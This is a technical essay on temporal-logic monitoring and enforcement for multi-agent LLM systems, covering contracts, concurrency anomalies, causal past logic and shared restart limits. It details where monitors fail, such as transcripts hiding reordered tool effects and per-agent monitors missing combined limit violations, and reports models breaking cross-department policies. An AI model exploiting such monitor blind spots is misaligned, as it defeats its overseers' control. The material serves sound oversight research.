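An agent can miss a backup because it forgot or because the storage server was down. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, separate these cases. Their contracts consist of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent, both written in LTL on finite traces. A contract has one of three values during a run:

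- "Idle" means that the assumption has failed permanently, so the agent no longer owes the guarantee.
- "Fail" means that the agent has permanently violated the guarantee while the assumption could still hold.
- "Active" covers everything else, including duties that the agent has not yet fulfilled.

Suppose the guarantee is G(delete → F backup). After a deletion, the contract remains active until the session ends, and it fails if no backup has followed by then. The same program can block actions during the run, but with a liveness guarantee like this one there is no violating action to block.

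A maintenance agent that never stops never reaches the end of a session, when the contract could fail. The company could treat each day as a separate session, but the contract would then fail if the agent deleted records just before midnight and made the backup just after.

If the company assumes that the server is always reachable, a single short outage makes the assumption permanently false, and the agent has no duties under the contract for the rest of the session. During a live run, the program also blocks the agent when an assumption fails. A weaker assumption, such as "the server is never unreachable for two steps in a row", remains true if an outage lasts only one step.

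Xiao and colleagues add counters to their language, so a limit of 100 deletions needs only a simple comparison, not a hundred nested operators. They describe their results on four benchmarks as competitive with those of model judges, classifiers and other guardrails. The checks are also orders of magnitude faster and give the same verdict every time.

### Which studies test repetition?

The table separates rules of the form "A before B" from rules about repeated actions.

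| Study | Rules about precedence | Rules about repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Alamdari and colleagues | one package before another, measuring before boxing | at most one loading, a duty in the next step after every trigger |
| Kekatos and colleagues | approval before a risky action | a rate limit, on constructed logs only |
| Kamath and colleagues | identification before access | none in the examples above |
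| Elkoussy and Perez | the sequence of different calls | the number of calls, the order of repeated calls |
| Xiao and colleagues | approval before a refund | call limits and a response to every trigger, as part of the language |

The most direct evidence about repetition comes from Alamdari and colleagues and from Elkoussy and Perez. The recurring duties that Alamdari and colleagues test depend on a trigger. For example, an agent has to walk through a door only if it has opened one. The loops in Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL benchmark belong to tasks that end. Neither experiment tests a duty like making a backup every 24 hours for as long as the agent exists. Testing that would require long recordings with real timestamps, including periods in which the agent does nothing.

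### Harm in the content of text

Temporal rules about tool calls can miss harm in what the agent writes. Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29% of the STAC cases are of this kind, such as when an agent sends a harmful message with an ordinary email tool. The problem is worse in R-Judge, where many unsafe records involve privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice. Their five rules barely distinguished unsafe R-Judge records from safe ones, flagging 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

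A labelling function can partly solve this problem, because propositions can also describe content. If a classifier recognises personal data, the company can write G((send ∧ personal) → O consent). The monitor is then only as reliable as the classifier. Labelling was highly accurate in the TRAC experiments, but the questions there were concrete, such as whether the agent had taken a knife, and misinformation is much harder to recognise.

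Elkoussy and Perez tried a simple content check, which requires every identifier, file path and number in an answer to have appeared in an earlier tool result, so that the agent cannot invent them. In 1,917 runs with questions about program code, 20.9% of the answers passed this check, but only 6.4% passed when a language model judged whether the tool results supported every claim. One weakness of the check is that refusals always pass, because they contain no identifiers.

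Temporal logic cannot decide whether a message is harmful. If the harm lies entirely in one message, a classifier alone can detect it. Temporal rules become useful when the same message is acceptable at one point but not at another, or when it is acceptable once but not if repeated fifty times.

The objection applies to backups too. If the backup tool reports success every night but writes an empty file, the agent satisfies any rule about calls to that tool. The company can prevent this by having the labelling function count a backup only after a program has restored the copy and compared it with the database.

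## What do these logics miss when agents act at the same time?

Suppose the company adds a second maintenance agent. Agent 1 maintains the customer database and agent 2 the order database. Each agent freezes its database (blocks all changes to it) while copying it. A restored system is consistent only if both copies date from the same moment, so the company wants both databases to be frozen at the same time, again and again.

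Two agents can each freeze their own database infinitely often without both databases ever being frozen at the same step. On the trace (frozen₁, frozen₂)^ω, for example, GF frozen₁ and GF frozen₂ are true, but GF(frozen₁ ∧ frozen₂) is false. The persistence properties FG frozen₁ and FG frozen₂, by contrast, together imply that both databases stay frozen from some step onwards.

In the coincidence problem, a planner could calculate whether two phases overlap because every phase had a fixed length. Agents that choose their own times have no fixed cycle, so the company has to require the overlap explicitly. For example, it can make agent 1 wait for agent 2:

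G(frozen₁ → (frozen₁ U (frozen₁ ∧ frozen₂))).

Together with GF frozen₁, this implies GF(frozen₁ ∧ frozen₂). The drawback is that nobody can change the customer database until agent 2 responds.

### Parallel actions in a single sequence

A log usually contains one event per step, even when several agents act at the same time. This representation is called interleaving. If agent 1 does a while agent 2 does b, the log shows either a then b or b then a. A system that does one action after the other, in either order, produces the same two sequences. LTL formulas are true or false of sequences, so no LTL formula can tell the two systems apart.

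Whether a and b run in parallel or in succession matters if they take time, but not if they are instantaneous and unrelated. For example, two one-hour backups take one hour in parallel but two hours in succession. The difference becomes visible if the log records each backup's start and end as separate events. Parallel backups can then produce six orders of the four events. The backups overlap in four of these orders, and successive backups can produce only the other two. The formula F(running₁ ∧ running₂), which means that both backups are running at once at some point, can be true only for the parallel system.

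A model can also miss errors in how agents share resources if it treats several operations as one step. Suppose two agents each add 1 to a shared count of copies, which starts at 0. If the model treats each increase as one step, the count always ends at 2. But each agent actually reads the count and then writes a new value. In four of the six possible orders, both agents read 0 before either writes, so both write 1 and one copy goes uncounted. A proof that the count always ends at 2 would therefore hold for the model but not for the system.

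Models can also let agents move simultaneously. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, describe two processes that can each change one variable from false to true. If they move together, both variables can change in a single step. In an interleaved version, a scheduler picks one process at a time, so there is always a state in which only one variable has changed. Only the simultaneous model therefore lets both variables change without breaking a rule that they must always be equal.

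Konur lists partial-order temporal logics as a separate class. These logics can leave two events unordered instead of forcing them into a sequence.

### Whose next step?

The operator X refers to the next step of the whole trace, which may belong to another agent. Suppose agent 1 must make a backup immediately after each deletion:

G(delete₁ → X backup₁).

If agent 2 runs a query between the deletion and the backup, the formula is false, even though agent 1 followed its instructions. The bounded rule "a backup in any three consecutive steps" has the same weakness, because agent 2 can take all three steps.

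One remedy is to refer to agent 1's own next step. Let turn₁ be true whenever agent 1 acts. The rule becomes

G(delete₁ → X(¬turn₁ U (turn₁ ∧ backup₁))).

After the deletion, the formula skips any steps of other agents and requires a backup at agent 1's next step.

Another remedy is to avoid X. An LTL formula without X has the same truth value on two traces that differ only in how often they repeat a state before moving on. Such repetition is called stuttering. If agent 2's query changes none of the propositions in a formula about agent 1, it only repeats the current state and cannot affect the formula's truth value.

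This works for propositions about lasting states but not for momentary events. When agent 2 acts between the two events, the sequence "delete, backup" becomes "delete, nothing, backup", and the blank step does not repeat the step before or after it. The log should therefore use propositions such as "unsaved deletions exist", which stays true until the backup.

Dropping X also makes it impossible to count consecutive identical steps. "At least two backups" has to be written as "a backup is running, later none is, and later one is running again". The recurrence formula GF backup doesn't use X, so it stays the same.

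The past-time operator Y causes no problem in the strict deletion rule, G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve)), because a query by another agent does not change whether ¬delete S approve holds. But the rule must distinguish the agents. If the supervisor approves a deletion by agent 1 and agent 2 then deletes something, agent 2's deletion satisfies the rule and agent 1's later deletion violates it. Writing a separate copy of the rule for each agent, with delete₁ and approve₁ for agent 1, solves this.

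### 34,650 orders

If three agents each carry out four actions in a fixed order, their actions can be interleaved in 34,650 ways. This is 495 × 70, because there are 495 ways to choose which four of the twelve steps belong to agent 1 and 70 ways to choose agent 2's steps from the remaining eight. A fourth such agent raises the number to 63,063,000.

A model checker doesn't have to examine every order of the agents' steps, because many orders pass through the same states. If a state records only each agent's progress, each of the three agents has five possible positions, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states. There are more if different orders produce different data.

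Partial-order reduction saves work by exploring only some of the orders. Two actions are independent if neither can enable or disable the other and both orders lead to the same state. At a given state, the model checker can then follow a few of the available actions and postpone the rest, provided that:

- before one of the chosen actions happens, no other agent can reach an action that depends on it,
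- the chosen actions don't change any proposition in the formula,
- no loop in the reduced model postpones an available action forever, and
- the formula doesn't contain X.

If all twelve actions in the example are independent and irrelevant to the formula, the model checker needs to explore only one order, so it visits 13 states instead of 125.

The condition about loops is especially important for agents that run forever. Suppose agent 1 can repeat a harmless query that returns the system to the same state. A model checker that always followed the query first would complete the loop and stop without checking agent 2's actions, so it would miss an unapproved deletion by agent 2.

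Independence is also hard to establish for language-model agents. Two tools that read different tables are independent, but a general tool such as run_command might change anything. The model checker has to treat it as dependent on every other action, so it can skip far fewer orderings.

### Fairness for each agent

With several agents, it matters whether a fairness assumption covers the system as a whole or each agent separately. GF(backup₁ ∨ backup₂) requires only that at least one agent keeps making backups, so agent 1 can satisfy it alone. The company needs GF backup₁ ∧ GF backup₂, which requires both agents to keep making them.

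Suppose both agents use a storage server that accepts one connection at a time. Agent 1 connects at every second step, and agent 2 never connects. The server is available to agent 2 only at every other step, so weak fairness allows this trace and only strong fairness for agent 2 excludes it.

The interleaved models of Alur and colleagues have one fairness constraint per agent, which requires the scheduler to select that agent infinitely often. Weak and strong fairness coincide here because the scheduler can always select any agent. Alur and colleagues write that, in their model of a message protocol, this constraint guarantees that a sender who is ready to send will eventually do so. But the model also allows the sender to stay where it is each time the scheduler selects it. The sender can therefore be selected infinitely often without ever sending, so the guarantee needs a further assumption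 about the sender.

Giving language-model agents turns in rotation has the same limit, since an agent can spend all its turns on something other than backups.

### Writing on the basis of outdated information

Language-model agents take an unusually long time between reading data and writing results. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) models each operation in three phases. The agent reads shared data and the list of available tools, takes seconds or minutes to generate its response, and then writes its results in one step. Other agents can change the shared data while the agent is generating.

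In Khan's constructed example, a booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts the reservation, another agent changes the date to 21 June. The booking agent then reserves a flight for the old date, although no component has malfunctioned.

Khan's catalogue lists five such anomalies, which are versions of problems known from databases and distributed systems. The examples in the table apply them to the maintenance agents.

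| Anomaly | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent writes after another agent has changed a value it read | Agent 1 plans deletions under a five-year limit that agent 2 has just raised to seven |
| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that disappeared after it planned the call | The company replaces the backup tool while agent 1 is generating |
| Causal cascade | An operation survives although the system has undone an operation it relied on | Agent 2 keeps a schedule based on a withdrawn plan |
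| Tool-effect reordering | Tool calls take effect in a different order from the one the agent issued | A deletion takes effect before the backup that should precede it |
| Split view | Two agents read different values from different copies of the same data | The agents see different retention limits |

Temporal logic can express stale generation if the log records reads and writes separately. If agent 1 reads the shared value at the start of every operation, the rule is

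G(write₁ → ¬(¬read₁ S change₂)).

The part in brackets is true if agent 2 has changed the value since agent 1 last read it. Khan's definition also requires the new value to differ from the one agent 1 read. If the log recorded each operation as a single event at the moment of its write, agent 2's change would appear to come before agent 1's operation, and no formula could detect the anomaly.

### What Khan's proofs cover

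Khan defined the first four anomalies in TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic, and used its model checker TLC to find an example of each. Split view needs several copies of the data, so Khan handled it in a separate model. The searches for the four examples used at most two agents, two shared data items and four operations. An example found in such a small system also exists in every larger one, since the extra agents can stay idle. However, finding no example in a small system doesn't rule one out in a larger system.

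The state space in these runs also grew quickly with the number of agents and operations. A related check with two agents, one data item and three operations covered about 9.3 million states in 38 seconds. With three agents and at least six operations, TLC had explored more than 150 million states when it reached its ten-minute limit.

Khan also used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove 274 statements about detectors and prevention methods. They form a chain of four guarantees, each excluding one more anomaly than the last. The detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordering match their definitions exactly, but the one for causal cascades checks a broader condition, so it can raise false alarms.

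The proofs rely on unproved assumptions, including that the locks that keep threads apart are correct. Khan deployed only the protection against stale generation in the main experiments with language models. The proofs also don't show that a detected anomaly changed an agent's decision, because the agent might have written the same thing after reading the new value.

### How often the anomalies occurred

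The frequency of stale generation depended almost entirely on how the agents shared data.

| Runs | Runs with stale generation |
|---|---|
| A planner followed by an executor | 1 of 100 |
| Three agents handling a support ticket | 35 of 100 |
| An editor and a reviewer sharing a document | 100 of 100 |
| Five template scenarios without shared data | 0 of 500 |
| One template scenario with a shared workspace | 90 of 100 |
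| Recordings from the MAST collection | 0 of 600 |

Khan designed the first three workloads to produce different rates, so they test the detector rather than show how common the anomaly is. The template scenarios imitate published examples for the agent frameworks LangGraph and AutoGen. In the shared-workspace scenario, 89 of the 90 cases involved two different agents, which the definition requires.

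MAST contains recorded runs of existing multi-agent systems. Khan could convert only 600 of its 1,242 recordings, and few of these contain the necessary pattern of reading and later writing shared data. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems that do share data this way.

Stale information also mattered more to some agents than to others. Khan gave agents the current value instead of the outdated one and compared their decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the support engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. A monitor that stopped every stale write would often interrupt the editor for no benefit.

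Locking shared data prevented stale generation in all three designed workloads. It raised costs most for the support tickets, to 1.6 times the unprotected cost with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A cheaper method checks before each write whether the data has changed since the agent read it. The version Khan tested still left stale generation in 3% of the support-ticket runs, because it didn't check operations that only read data.

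The reordering experiment is particularly relevant to monitors. LangGraph's standard component for tool calls starts all calls from one turn at the same time, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps, from creating it to sending it live traffic. GPT-4o-mini often issued several calls in one turn, and their effects occurred in the wrong order in 22 of 30 runs. In some of those 22 runs, traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Effects occurred in the wrong order in 2 of 30 runs with Llama 3.2 and in none with Claude Haiku 4.5, which issued only one call per turn.

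The tools' effects and delays were simulated, so these rates don't predict how often real systems fail. But the transcript listed the results in the order the model issued the calls, even when the effects happened in a different order. A monitor that checks G(traffic → O created) on the transcript would find no violation, because it needs the times at which the calls took effect. Running the calls one after another removed the reordering in all 33 turns with several calls.

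### What an agent can secure

The formulas so far describe what happens. The company may also want to know whether agent 1 can keep making backups whatever agent 2 does. LTL cannot express this because it cannot separate one agent's choices from another's.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur and colleagues introduced, adds an operator for groups of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. A strategy specifies a move for every possible history. In the underlying model, each agent chooses a move at each step, and their combined choices determine the next state.

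The branching-time logic CTL covers only the two extremes, in which either all agents cooperate or none do. Compare these formulas:

- ∀G ∃F backup₁ means that a backup always remains possible if all agents cooperate.
- ∀G ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F backup₁ means that agent 1 can always bring about a backup, even against the resistance of the others.

If agent 2 can occupy the storage server forever but doesn't have to, only the first formula is true.

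Interleaving, which models simultaneous actions as a sequence, can change what an agent is able to guarantee. Suppose two agents must each choose one of two storage slots, and a backup succeeds only if they choose different ones. Agent 1 tries to make the backup succeed, and agent 2, which is faulty, tries to make it fail. Neither can guarantee its goal if they choose simultaneously, but whoever chooses second can if they take turns. An interleaved model therefore gives one agent information that it wouldn't have in reality.

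### Still able to, or able to forever?

ATL requires a group operator directly before every temporal operator. Its extension ATL* removes this restriction, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ can precede any LTL formula. This difference matters for recurrence.

Suppose the storage has room for exactly one more backup. The system has two states:

| State | Possible actions | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| ready | wait | ready |
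| ready | make a backup | full |
| full | wait | full |

The ATL formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F backup₁ says that agent 1 can act so that it always remains able to make a backup. This is true in the state "ready", because the agent can wait forever without giving up the option. The ATL* formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩GF backup₁ says that the agent can make backups forever. This is false, because a single backup leads to a dead end. (ATL attaches propositions to states rather than actions, so a formal model would add a separate state for the backup itself.)

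The company should therefore check the ATL* formula. The ATL formula ∀G ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F backup₁ is stricter, since it requires agent 1 to be able to bring about a backup from every reachable state. If it is true, agent 1 can keep making backups forever. But it is false for an agent that could fill the storage by mistake, even if the agent has a strategy that avoids this.

### The cost of questions about ability

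Alur and colleagues show that, if every agent can see the whole state, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to its length multiplied by the number of transitions. To evaluate ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F backup₁, a program starts with the set of states in which a backup happens. It then adds every state from which agent 1 can force the next state to be in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. However, each combination of moves counts as a transition, so ten agents with five moves each produce 9,765,625 transitions from a single state.

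Model checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, as hard as LTL synthesis, which ATL* can express. For a fixed formula such as ⟨⟨1⟩⟩GF backup₁, it takes only polynomial time in the size of the model.

If agents see different parts of the state and remember everything they have seen, no algorithm can decide every case of model checking, even for ATL. Alur and colleagues reported this based on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

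The proof turns any Turing machine into a game in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate against agent 3. Agent 3's choices lead to different histories, which represent the cells of the machine's tape and the gaps between them. An agent must make the same move in histories it cannot distinguish. Agent 1 cannot distinguish a cell from the gap on one side of it, and agent 2 cannot distinguish it from the gap on the other side. The correct move at one cell therefore determines the moves at its neighbours, which carries information along the tape. Any wrong move leads to an error state. Agents 1 and 2 can avoid errors forever if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

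The difficulty arises when agents with different information cooperate. Alur and colleagues show that if every group in the formula contains only one agent, the problem is decidable in exponential time for models in which the agents take turns. The problem is also decidable for agents without memory, because they have only finitely many strategies and a program can try them all.

Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that some cases with several agents and perfect memory are also decidable. One is hierarchical observation, in which the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the one below it. Two maintenance agents that each see only their own database don't meet this condition, but they would if agent 1 could also see everything that agent 2 sees.

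## What can one agent check when it sees only part of the run?

Suppose the supervisor approves a deletion and then withdraws the approval, but agent 2 deletes the records before the withdrawal reaches it. In a log sorted by time, the withdrawal comes before the deletion, so a monitor reading the log reports a violation, even though agent 2 could not have known about the withdrawal. If agent 2 has to check the rule itself before acting, the rule can only refer to events that agent 2 could have learned about by then.

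### Causal order and vector clocks

In 1978, Leslie Lamport defined an order on events based on how one event can influence another, either through an agent's own memory or through a message. One event comes causally before another if a chain of links leads from the first to the second. Each link goes either from an event to the same agent's next event or from the sending of a message to its receipt. The causal past of an event consists of the event itself and everything causally before it. Two events are concurrent if neither is in the other's causal past.

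Agents can track this order with vector clocks. A vector clock is a list with one counter for each participant. An agent adds one to its own counter at each of its events and attaches the list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it sets each counter in its list to the larger of the current and received values, then adds one to its own counter for the receipt.

In the following run, agent 2 learns of the approval only through agent 1. Each clock lists the counters for the supervisor, agent 1 and agent 2, in that order.

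| Place in the log | Event | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supervisor sends an approval to agent 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | Agent 2 makes a backup | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | Agent 1 receives the approval | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | Agent 1 forwards the approval to agent 2 | (1, 2, 0) |
| 4 | The supervisor sends a withdrawal to agent 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| 5 | Agent 2 receives the forwarded approval | (1, 2, 2) |
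| 6 | Agent 2 deletes the records | (1, 2, 3) |

The deletion's clock, (1, 2, 3), means that its causal past contains one event of the supervisor, two of agent 1 and three of agent 2. The withdrawal is the supervisor's second event, so it is not among them. One event is in the causal past of another exactly when none of its counters is larger than the other's corresponding counter. The withdrawal and the deletion are therefore concurrent. The log puts all events in a single sequence, with the withdrawal before the deletion, but this order had no effect on agent 2.

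### Causal Past Logic

*Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004) defines PT-DTL, a past-time logic whose formulas describe a distributed system from the viewpoint of one process. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adapts PT-DTL to language-model agents. The resulting logic, Causal Past Logic (CPL), is part of ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer writes one workflow for all agents and the software derives each agent's program. A CPL formula is a guard, a condition that one agent evaluates before it chooses a branch or repeats a loop.

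CPL adds two expressions to the usual past-time operators:

- @A(φ) is true if φ is true at the latest event of agent A in the causal past of the current event.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that same event of A.

The operators Y and S look back along the history of a single agent. In @A(φ S ψ), that agent is A, not the one evaluating the guard. For example, agent 2 could use the guard

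@supervisor(¬withdraw S approve)

before a deletion. In the run above, the latest visible event of the supervisor is the approval, so the guard is true and agent 2 may delete. The guard becomes false as soon as agent 2 receives the withdrawal, or any message from an agent that already knows of it.

In CPL, if agent 2 has never heard from the supervisor, directly or indirectly, every formula that begins with @supervisor is false. PT-DTL instead assumes that all processes know each other's initial values. CPL's convention makes the guard above cautious, because silence doesn't count as approval, but it also makes negation risky. The guard ¬@supervisor(withdraw) is true when nothing has arrived from the supervisor, so an agent cut off from the network could delete anything.

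CPL has no time bounds, although its guards can compare timestamps that agents store as variables. *TPTL-dist* (2026) includes time constraints in the logic itself, along with past-time and future-time operators and basic statements about what agents have learned through messages.

### A test result that is out of date

Bollig's main example is a team of coding agents. An Orchestrator sends a patch to two reviewers (a TestRunner and a Security agent), which work at the same time. A Committer decides whether to merge the patch. The reviewers may correct themselves later, for example when an additional test finds a fault after the required tests have passed.

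For the tests, the Committer's guard has two parts:

- @TestRunner.candidate = candidate
- @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

The equality ensures that the result is for the version the Committer is about to merge. The formula with "since" requires a pass with no failure or new review after it. Two similar conditions apply to the Security agent.

The table shows one possible history of the TestRunner.

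| TestRunner's event | Status | Is the "since" formula true here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receives the patch | pending | no |
| 2. Completes the required tests | passed | yes |
| 3. Sends the result to the Committer | passed | yes |
| 4. Starts an additional test | checking | yes |
| 5. Finds a fault | failed | no |
| 6. Sends the failure to the Committer | failed | no |

Suppose the message from event 3 has arrived and the one from event 6 is still in transit when the Orchestrator proposes the merge. The latest TestRunner event that the Committer can see is event 3, where the formula is true. If the Security agent has also cleared the patch, the guard permits the merge, although an observer who could see all events would block it.

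The guard is correct as a rule about what the Committer knows, but the company still ends up with a faulty patch. If that is too risky, the Committer can ask the TestRunner for confirmation and wait for the reply. A reply sent after event 5 brings the failure into the Committer's causal past. The Committer would still miss a fault found after the reply, unless the TestRunner stops testing until the merge is complete.

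The position of "since" is easy to get wrong. Suppose the TestRunner reports a pass, then finds a fault without reporting it, starts a new check and reports that the check is under way. Evaluated along the TestRunner's history, the formula is false, because a failure has followed the pass. If someone writes S outside the brackets, as in

@TestRunner(status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S @TestRunner(status = passed),

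the formula follows the Committer's history instead. The Committer has seen "passed" and then "checking", but never "failed", so this version is true. A coding agent running GPT-6 Astra made the same kind of mistake in one of three attempts at a similar guard. Tests that it had generated itself exposed the error, and it corrected the formula. All three final versions gave the right result on each of the 27 possible histories of three status updates.

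### What each message carries

To evaluate a guard, an agent needs to know what was true at other agents' events. ZipperGen therefore attaches monitoring data to the messages that agents already send. Each agent stores its vector clock and a table with one row per agent. The row for agent B contains the truth value of every part of every guard at B's latest visible event, and any of B's variables that the guards mention.

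When an agent receives a message, its monitor

1. compares the two vector clocks and copies the row for each agent about which the sender knows more,
2. takes the larger value of each counter,
3. sets aside its own previous truth values and adds one to its own counter, and
4. updates its variables and computes its own new row, using the step-by-step rules for past-time operators.

Sending involves only the last two steps, after which the monitor attaches the clock and the table to the message.

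In the code-review example, the Committer's counter for the TestRunner is 3 after the first report. The failure report carries the value 6, so the Committer replaces the TestRunner's row when that report arrives. If the reports arrived in the opposite order, the Committer would already have the value 6 and would not copy the older row. In that case, a program that always used the latest report to arrive would wrongly accept the pass.

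The table has a fixed size for a given workflow, but the counters grow with every event. Some growth is unavoidable because deterministic agents with finitely many states cannot always tell which of them has the latest information when any number of messages can be in transit.

### What has been proved and measured

Bollig proved that the value an agent's monitor computes at an event always equals the formula's value at that event under the definition of CPL. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorem. The verification covers the definitions and the update method, but not the Python code, the finite tables or the size estimates.

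The theorem also assumes that each message delivers the sender's monitoring data intact. But information can also reach an agent without a message, such as when agent 2 reads a file that agent 1 wrote. The vector clocks don't record this connection unless the framework treats the write and read as a message.

With four agents, the complete code-review guard took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. Bollig also ran larger artificial tests:

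| Guard | Agents | Time to process a received message | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 conditions | 2 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 conditions | 32 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 64 conditions | 8 | 0.76 ms | 14.1 KB |
| 128 conditions on 128 variables | 8 | 2.90 ms | 58.0 KB |

These times exclude encoding and transmitting the data, but they are negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond. Message size matters more, because it grows in proportion to the number of agents and every message carries the full table. Bollig notes that it would help to use an optimisation from PT-DTL that limits the clocks to agents named in the guards.

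### Monitors that question each other

A CPL guard immediately checks a condition on one agent's causal past, but some rules concern the whole system at one moment. For example, each agent may see only its own database, while the company wants to confirm that all three databases were frozen at the same step at least once, written F(frozen₁ ∧ frozen₂ ∧ frozen₃).

*Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) splits formula progression among monitors that each see only part of the run. Each monitor rewrites the formula as far as it can. If it needs a proposition that it cannot see, it turns that proposition into a question about the past instead of treating it as false, then sends the remaining formula to a monitor that can answer the question.

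Suppose all three databases are frozen at step 1, but not at step 0:

- At step 1, monitor 3 sees that database 3 is frozen. It asks monitor 1 whether databases 1 and 2 were frozen at that step too.
- At step 2, monitor 1 looks up its own record, confirms that database 1 was frozen and passes the rest of the question to monitor 2.
- At step 3, monitor 2 confirms that database 2 was frozen, and the verdict is "true".

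The verdict comes two steps late. Bauer and Falcone proved that with n monitors the delay never exceeds n steps, so each monitor needs to store only the last n events. No monitor gives a verdict that a central LTL3 monitor would not give, so GF backup stays inconclusive here too.

The method also needs fewer messages than sending everything to a central monitor. With three components and 1,000 random formulas of each size, it used about a quarter as many. For formulas based on the patterns of Dwyer's group, it used between 4% and 22% as many, and the average delay was less than one step. These figures count messages rather than bytes, and a formula can be much longer than an event. The central monitor in the comparison received a message from every component at every step, and it would have needed fewer if components had reported only changes.

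This method is hard to use for language-model agents mainly because it assumes that all components move in step and that a message sent at one step always arrives by the next. This is realistic for a car's data network, but not for agents that take anywhere from seconds to minutes to respond. Later work removes other limitations. The formulas in progression can grow as they travel between components, so *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) instead uses a data structure of predictable size that tracks an automaton. It also lets designers write separate specifications for different parts of a system.

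### Two restarts each

The delay is acceptable if the company only wants to know what happened, but it is a serious problem if the agents must not exceed a shared limit. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rate limit of at most two actuations of a device within six hours on the log of one agent. Suppose instead both maintenance agents can restart the storage server, and the company allows at most two restarts in any six hours. Each agent has a monitor that counts its own restarts.

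| Hour | Restart by | Agent 1's count | Agent 2's count | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | agent 1 | 2 | 1 | **3** |
| 5 | agent 2 | 2 | 2 | **4** |

The agents break the rule at hour 4, but neither monitor reports anything. A cleverer monitor for agent 1 would not help, because agent 1 would see exactly the same events if agent 2 had never restarted the server, and then there would be no violation. Its monitor has to give the same verdict in both cases. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves a similar result for spending. If two agents share a budget of 10 and have spent nothing, either can validly spend 6, but if both do, they exceed the budget by 2.

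Exchanging counts helps only if the messages arrive in time. Agent 1 could use a CPL guard that adds its own recent restarts to @agent2.restarts, which would prevent the third restart if agent 2's report had arrived by hour 4. But suppose the server has been restarted once, both agents know this, and both decide at the same moment to restart it again. Each counts one earlier restart and goes ahead, which makes three. Neither new restart is in the causal past of the other, so any pair of guards that would allow each restart on its own allows both.

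Language models do not reliably avoid such combined violations by themselves. Wu and Gong (2026, *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*) tested eight models in workflows across company departments, where actions that each looked acceptable locally could together break a policy. The models violated the policies in 14% to 98% of cases, and more often when data moved between departments. Wu and Gong conclude that such systems benefit from a central enforcement layer above the individual agents.

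### Enforcing a shared limit

A central monitor can count the restarts if both agents report them. But if it only receives reports, it detects the third restart after it has happened. To prevent the third restart, the agents must ask for permission before each restart and wait for an answer. The simplest place for this check is the restart tool itself, provided there is no other way to restart the server.

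A shared counter lets the agents do the check themselves, but checking and reserving must be a single operation. *Token Budgets* (2026) compares several designs in which three agents run at the same time on one budget. In the unlocked design, an agent checks the budget before calling a language model and records the cost afterwards, so all three can pass the check before any of them records a cost. In the locked design, an agent reserves the estimated cost, releases the lock before calling the model, and then returns what it did not use.

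Errors in shared data also occur in real software. Khan reproduced one in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, where one update silently overwrote another. A shared restart counter with this fault would undercount restarts.

With quotas, the agents don't need to communicate. If each of two agents may restart the server once in any six hours, the total cannot exceed two. But an agent cannot use another's unused share. If the server needs two restarts while only agent 1 is working, agent 1 can make only one of them. The set-up in *Token Budgets* shows how wasteful this can be. A budget of 60 units split three ways gives each agent 20, but a call is estimated to need 31, so none of them may start. With a budget of 100, each agent gets 33, and all three complete their calls, using 69 units in total.

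Transferable permits are more flexible. The company issues two permits. Each allows one restart, then becomes valid again more than six hours later. An agent can send its permit to the other agent, along with the time of its last use, but then can't use it until it comes back. Each permit allows at most one restart in any six hours, however often it changes hands.

| Remedy | Delay before a restart | Main cost | If the connection fails |
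|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor that receives reports | none | discovers violations too late | violations go unnoticed |
| Central monitor that gives permission | one request and reply | every restart depends on it | no restarts |
| Shared counter with reservations | one request and reply, plus any wait for the lock | unused reservations block others until returned | no restarts |
| Fixed quotas | none | unused shares go to waste | agents continue within their quotas |
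| Transferable permits | none for an agent that holds a valid permit | messages to move permits | agents can use only the permits they hold |

For a limit as low as two, I expect asking the restart tool for permission to work best, since a short wait before a restart hardly matters. Quotas suit limits in the hundreds, where each agent's share is large enough to cover ordinary variation.

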